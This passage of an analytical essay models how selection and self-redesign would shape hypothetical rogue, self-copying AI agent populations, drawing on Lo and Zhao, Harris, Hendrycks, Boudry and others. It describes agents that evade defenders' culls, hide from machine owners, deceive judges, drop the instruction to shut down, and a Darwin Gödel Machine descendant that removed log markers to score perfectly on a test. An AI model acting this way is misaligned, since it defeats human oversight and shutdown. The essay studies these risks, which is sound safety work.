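### While the population grows, and when defenders cull it

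These estimates apply to a population that already fills its hardware. During the roughly 17 doublings it takes to get there, a variant with s = 0.1 gains only a factor of five on the rest, so if it started as 1 agent in 10,000, it would end as 1 in 2,000. To reach nine tenths of the population in those 17 generations, it would have to leave almost twice as many copies as its rivals in each generation.

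Redesign may not have time either. At 54 minutes per doubling, growth ends in 15 hours, half the length of one 30-hour test. With losses like those of the Mirai botnet, a population on home devices grows for about three months, long enough for a single line to run one or two tests. Inherited notes suit this growth phase better, because agents write them while copying themselves and don't need separate trials. If each hand-over closes 27% of the remaining gap, less than a tenth of the original gap is left after eight generations. Most of what a young population learned about copying itself would probably come from notes.

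Selection is faster during a cull. If defenders remove every agent except those of one resistant variant within a day, that variant becomes the entire population in one generation, and no learning or redesign can match that. Even if one ordinary agent in a thousand escaped by luck, the variant would have a thousandfold advantage (Δ = 6.9). By Lo and Zhao's condition, the ordinary agents would have to close more than 99.9% of the gap in that generation to keep up.

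If no variant is already resistant before a cull, the few agents that escape do so by luck. They are still as easy to recognise as the rest, and have to change themselves before the next cull.

Redesign has a better chance if the cull is slower. If defenders took ten days to remove the agents, a text-only population could complete six 40-hour cycles in that time, about as many as the model requires, but the agents would first have to work out what was giving them away.

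## What does selection still decide among agents that redesign themselves?

Selection and redesign may push the population in different directions, which a comparison of their speeds alone overlooks. Redesign keeps changes that the agents' evaluator scores well, while selection favours changes that lead to more copies. If a change does well by both measures, redesign will often produce it first. When the measures conflict, redesign may quickly change most agents in one way while selection slowly favours the few that changed in another.

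### When the evaluator is wrong

Lo and Zhao also study their model when the evaluator has the wrong target. In the earlier example with two routes to new machines, the best lineage uses route a 60% of the time after the environment shifts. Suppose the agents' test relies partly on old records, so it rewards using that route 50% of the time. The agents search and learn as before, but every step now takes them towards 50%.

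Lo and Zhao prove that agents using a wrong test improve their scores on it exactly as fast as they would on a correct one, and that trying more variants raises those scores even faster. But the agents settle at the wrong target and then lose a fixed amount of growth every generation. The population can still recover, because the few agents that already used the right mix of routes outgrow the rest. Their advantage equals the growth that the others lose, so selection corrects a large error quickly and a small one very slowly.

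The table applies this to a correct variant that starts as one agent in 10,000. A generation lasts seven days, as in the home-device scenario.

| Use of route a that the test rewards | Growth lost per generation | Generations until the correct variant is half the population | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.192 | About 50 | 1 year |
| 50% | 0.020 | About 450 | 9 years |
| 58% | 0.0008 | About 11,000 | 210 years |

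A test that rewards using route a 30% of the time is worse than no test, because the agents already used it 40% of the time before they began to redesign themselves. A test that rewards 58% reduces growth so little that the slow correction hardly matters. With a test that rewards 50%, redesign removes three quarters of the original loss within about ten generations, but it also removes most of the correct variant's advantage. The loss then takes about 520 generations to fall to 1% of its original value, compared with 145 under selection alone.

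The correction also depends on agents that take no part in the redesign. In the model, the correct variant never changes its behaviour. A rogue population could redesign itself faster by sending every approved change to all its running agents, but a mistaken update would then overwrite the correct variant too. Selection would have nothing left to favour, and no agents would remain to expose the mistake.

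One test used on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that rewrites its own scaffold, proved faulty. The system's models sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, and the researchers detected this with markers in the agents' logs. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the false claims remained. An archive that picks parents by their scores would favour such an agent.

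Selection is harder to cheat, because a rogue agent whose setup program reported success without installing anything would make no copies of itself.

But selection corrects only errors that reduce the number of copies an agent leaves. Suppose the agents' tests no longer check whether a new version obeys the instruction to shut down when a machine's owner asks. This is a serious error by the standard of the original aim, but if agents that ignore the instruction leave 5% more copies, selection will make them more common. On home devices, the descendants of one such agent would make up half of a population of 133,000 in about 242 generations, or four and a half years. In a data-centre population of 10,000, this would take about six months.

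### A family tree of self-designed programs

Lo and Zhao's agents adjust a single number, but an agent that rewrites its own code can produce a successor unlike anything before it. Harris models this as a tree in which each point is a program and its branches lead to the programs it might design next, each with some probability. A lineage never returns to an earlier program, which Harris considers realistic because there are so many possible programs. The number of possible programs that are no larger than a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

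People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this amount is the program's fitness. They don't control what the programs design.

In such a population, a program's own fitness says little about how its line will do. Harris therefore defines the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a line multiplies per generation over the very long run:

lineage exponent = limit of (size of the line after t generations)^(1/t)

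Suppose program A leaves three direct descendants, and every later program in its line leaves 1.1 on average. Program B leaves only one, but every later program in its line leaves 1.2 on average. A's line is three times as large as B's after one generation, but B's overtakes it after 14 and eventually makes up nearly the whole population. Selection therefore favors programs that are good at designing successors, as well as those that are good at spreading.

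Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is a little less fit than the last, no rivals exist to replace them and fitness can fall to zero. A less fit successor might also be a necessary step towards a much better one.

Keeping copies of what worked prevents a decline. Harris first assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only a minimum for long-run growth. If the chance is 10%, the long-run average growth factor can't stay below a tenth of the best reachable fitness, but mean fitness can still rise and fall forever.

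Harris gets a stronger result from a stronger condition called locking, under which every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, one that makes only exact copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's mean fitness approaches the highest value that any line of designs can reach. This happens because each good design leaves behind a line that can't get worse, and the best of these lines outgrow everything else.

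Under these conditions, the locked copies take over and programs that still redesign themselves almost disappear, although earlier redesign produced the designs being copied. This happens partly because Harris assumes that programs can become locked but never unlocked. The more general reason is that near the upper limit, a new design can hardly be better than its parent and can easily be worse, so exact copying loses fewer descendants to worse designs.

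If fitness has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking every locked line, and the population may then contain many failures. In one of Harris's examples, with a 10% chance of locking, almost 90% of programs at a given time can have no descendants, while mean fitness rises without limit.

Harris then considers a version in which people can be fooled. A program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from being useful and from deceiving the people who judge it. The two traits are inherited separately, and neither interferes with the other. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both rise to their maximum. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still game the tests, but they would gain nothing from learning to deceive a judge.

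Nobody judges the agents in a rogue population or allocates their computing power. The number of surviving copies is an objective measure, but selection on it would still reward deception, because the people and programs that remove agents can be fooled. An agent that passes for ordinary software lasts longer. If this advantage adds to the advantage of copying well, selection should favour both traits, as in Harris's result.

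Agents might also gain by deceiving one another. If they pool their test results, an agent could get others to adopt its version by reporting false successes for it. Harris's model doesn't cover this because its programs neither communicate nor merge. The model also rules out a lagging line copying a better design from a rival, which a rogue agent could do with one message.

### Does selection make agents selfish?

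Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that protect and spread themselves at the expense of others. His argument starts from Lewontin's three conditions, which he thinks AI development will meet. Boudry and Friederich accept that it may meet them, but reply that this does little to show that AIs will become selfish, because the conditions don't specify where the variants come from or who chooses among them. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, even though people choose which dogs reproduce.

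Hendrycks next observes that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich agree about wild animals but not about domesticated ones. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which produced meek and obedient dogs. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad meaning of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. They don't claim that domestication guarantees safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and armed forces could do the same with AIs.

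Evolution can also produce altruism, when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these exceptions would protect people from far more capable AIs. In a rogue population, the exception for relatives could make matters worse, because identical copies are more closely related than siblings. Selection could therefore favour agents that help one another while harming the owners of the machines they run on.

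Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies while people decide which AIs reproduce. They concede that AIs would pose a grave danger if they "went feral", reproduced without supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. But they don't think escaping human control must lead to blind selection, because intelligent agents could plan their own evolution. They ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution". This is persuasive for an AI that can foresee the effects of its changes, but an agent that runs on television boxes and can barely set up a server may be unable to plan its own evolution.

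The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment. One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* recounts how it produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races. Blind selection can therefore produce selfish behaviour in software that has no intelligence.

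Their disagreement is mostly about how long breeding stays under control. Müller and his co-authors point out that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect who is in charge, while AI companies select for intelligence, which reduces the advantage that keeps people in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control. That example shows that skill and a drive for power are separate, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can use a computer and copy files.

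In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders of complex AIs can test only behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the risk but replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, without knowing any genetics.

If one agent in 100,000 behaves disastrously, a breeder who tests 1,000 will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a population of 133,000 will probably contain at least one such agent. Rogue agents that design their successors would have this problem too, with fewer resources for testing than a company has.

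Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AIs could gain influence over people and use it to start replicating on their own. Boudry replies that a language model's deception only imitates people's, because how well it deceives doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be. Even if this is true of chatbots, it isn't true of a rogue population, where an agent that hides from its machine's owner leaves more copies.

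Boudry also accepts their point that an imperfect attempt to eradicate such agents would favour those that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race without a final winner, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That comparison is weak because parasites need their hosts alive, while an agent needs only working computers and electricity.

How soon selfish drives would appear depends on how many generations they take to evolve. Boudry writes of thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions in the other. A full population in data centres, at one generation a day, would take under three years to go through 1,000 generations and 2,700 years to go through a million. On home devices, 1,000 generations would take 19 years and a million would take 19,000 years.

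These figures are for building a new drive from nothing. Losing a restraint takes much less, since leaving one line out of a prompt can be enough. The agents' starting point also matters. A reader of Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors. The first rogue agents would likewise start with the habits a laboratory had trained into them, and habits that didn't reduce the number of copies an agent made could last a long time.

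Some of the disagreement comes from combining blind selection with deliberate redesign. A release from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, and quotes Steels calling its potential speed "deeply alarming". That speed comes from redesign, but the expectation that agents would be selfish is based on blind selection. The two processes would combine if selection favoured agents that aimed to spread, and those agents then redesigned themselves to serve that aim. Selection would only need to produce the aim, because the agents could design the other traits that would help them spread.

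A rogue population would therefore not fit neatly into either of Müller and colleagues' scenarios, because agents would set the criteria for their own changes and survival would determine which agents continued to change themselves. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) instead call for measurable thresholds and propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve.

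### Can any control hold selection off for ever?

According to a more pessimistic argument, even a single, well-designed AI is still subject to selection. Parts of any machine wear out, so an AI that lasts without human help must keep replacing its own hardware. Its pieces of hardware and code differ slightly, and some happen to work in ways that get them repaired and copied more often. These become more common over time, whether or not they serve the AI's aims.

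To stop this, the AI would need a controller that could predict and correct all such effects. According to the argument, no controller can do so, because the code's effects on the outside world are too complicated to model in full and the controller's own parts also change. Selection would eventually favour conditions that suit the machinery, and people might not survive those conditions.

An agent can protect its controller against damaged files by keeping several copies and comparing them. If each of three copies independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a majority is wrong only about three times in a million. Comparing copies doesn't reveal a flaw that all three share, such as a rule that made sense when the agent wrote it but has bad effects years later.

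A second objection is that selection may act too slowly to matter. The laws of physics also guarantee that humanity will end some day, but it doesn't follow that it will end this century. One critic expects selection inside a superintelligent AI to be so weak, and the AI so good at fixing errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun dies.

Proponents reply that human extinction would take at most a few hundred years, based on extrapolating the growth of energy use until its waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable. This calculation is about economic growth and doesn't include a rate of selection.

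A variant can have an advantage and still fail to spread. In a small population, chance overwhelms an advantage that is tiny compared with 1/N, where N is the population size, and a controller that removes variants faster than they spread can hold back even those with much larger advantages. So the argument's supporters go too far when they say that denying evolution requires assuming no variant ever has any advantage. They make a good case that selection never stops completely, but they don't show that it must overcome chance or control.

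### Could agents switch selection off?

Agents that wanted to keep their aims would have good reason to keep accidental changes from being inherited. Exact copying avoids most damage to files, but when an agent edits its notes, accidental side effects of the edits can still pass to its copies. A lineage could prevent this by making every new agent from one master set of files. Each agent could still learn and change its notes as it worked, but later agents would inherit those changes only if the lineage added them to the master.

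Similarly, a mutation in an animal's skin cell dies with the animal, and only mutations in the cells that produce eggs and sperm can reach its young. Boudry and Friederich list this separation among the features that affect how Darwinian a population is. In a lineage with a master set of files, only that set could evolve, even if 133,000 agents were running.

Checking notes before using them also delays the useful ones. If a rival lineage immediately used notes as good as those in Anthropic's tests, while the cautious lineage was still checking them, the rival would leave 1.87 times as many copies per generation. Starting from equal numbers, it would make up 99% of the population within eight generations. The cautious lineage would therefore need to update its master set often, and a mistake in any update would reach every new agent.

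Shared goals would help in a different way, by removing each agent's reason to cheat the others for the sake of its own copies. But blind selection can still favor cheaters that arise by accident. An agent that accidentally loses a line from its prompt, for example, may no longer share the goal that would have stopped it from cheating.

The lineage would therefore also need to police itself, by having agents inspect one another and remove those that had changed. This doesn't have to be perfect. If a variant leaves 1 + s copies for each copy that a normal agent leaves, and inspectors remove a fraction c of the variant's copies before they reproduce, its numbers relative to the rest change each generation by a factor of

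(1 + s) × (1 − c)

The variant dies out if inspectors catch more than a fraction s ÷ (1 + s) of its copies, where s is its advantage in copying. That threshold is one copy in eleven for an advantage of 10%, and half for a variant that leaves twice as many copies as the others.

Policing, like human defence, favours variants that inspectors can't detect. Agents would have an advantage over human defenders, since they could compare each other's files with the master set and wouldn't have to search the internet for suspects. A variant could still escape detection by changing the program that reports on its own files, so another agent would have to read them directly. Many agents might go uninspected for long periods if they run on hijacked machines that drop off the network every few days.

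These measures could nearly stop blind selection inside one lineage, but not selection between that lineage and its rivals. Suppose that inspections and extra tests left the lineage with 5% fewer copies each generation than an otherwise identical rival that skipped them. If the two started at the same size, the lineage would shrink to 1% of their combined population in about 90 generations, which is three months in data centres or 21 months on home devices.

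A lineage that also gave up redesign would be even more vulnerable. In Harris's model, a locked line's exponent equals its fitness, and any group of lines with a higher exponent takes over. If each locked agent leaves 1.2 copies per generation and rivals have reached 1.3, the locked share falls from half to 1% in 58 generations. Identical agents would also be easier for defenders to remove, since a method that detects one would detect them all.

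A controlled lineage could still win if it made up for its losses elsewhere. It would lose little by giving up blind selection, which would have added little to its fitness in most generations. If its tests were better than its rivals', its redesigns might gain more than the 5% it lost to inspections. It could also protect the machines it already held from other agents, or adopt its rivals' best tools after checking them.

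Otherwise, the lineages would need an agreement like the one Salib imagines about self-improvement. Even then, another agent could escape from a laboratory or a criminal's computer and become a rival that had not agreed to it.

Selection among a few lineages supplies little information. Picking one of five, for example, supplies about 2.3 bits, which is far too little to write a setup program. But it could be enough to determine whether the surviving agents kept or dropped the instruction to shut down.
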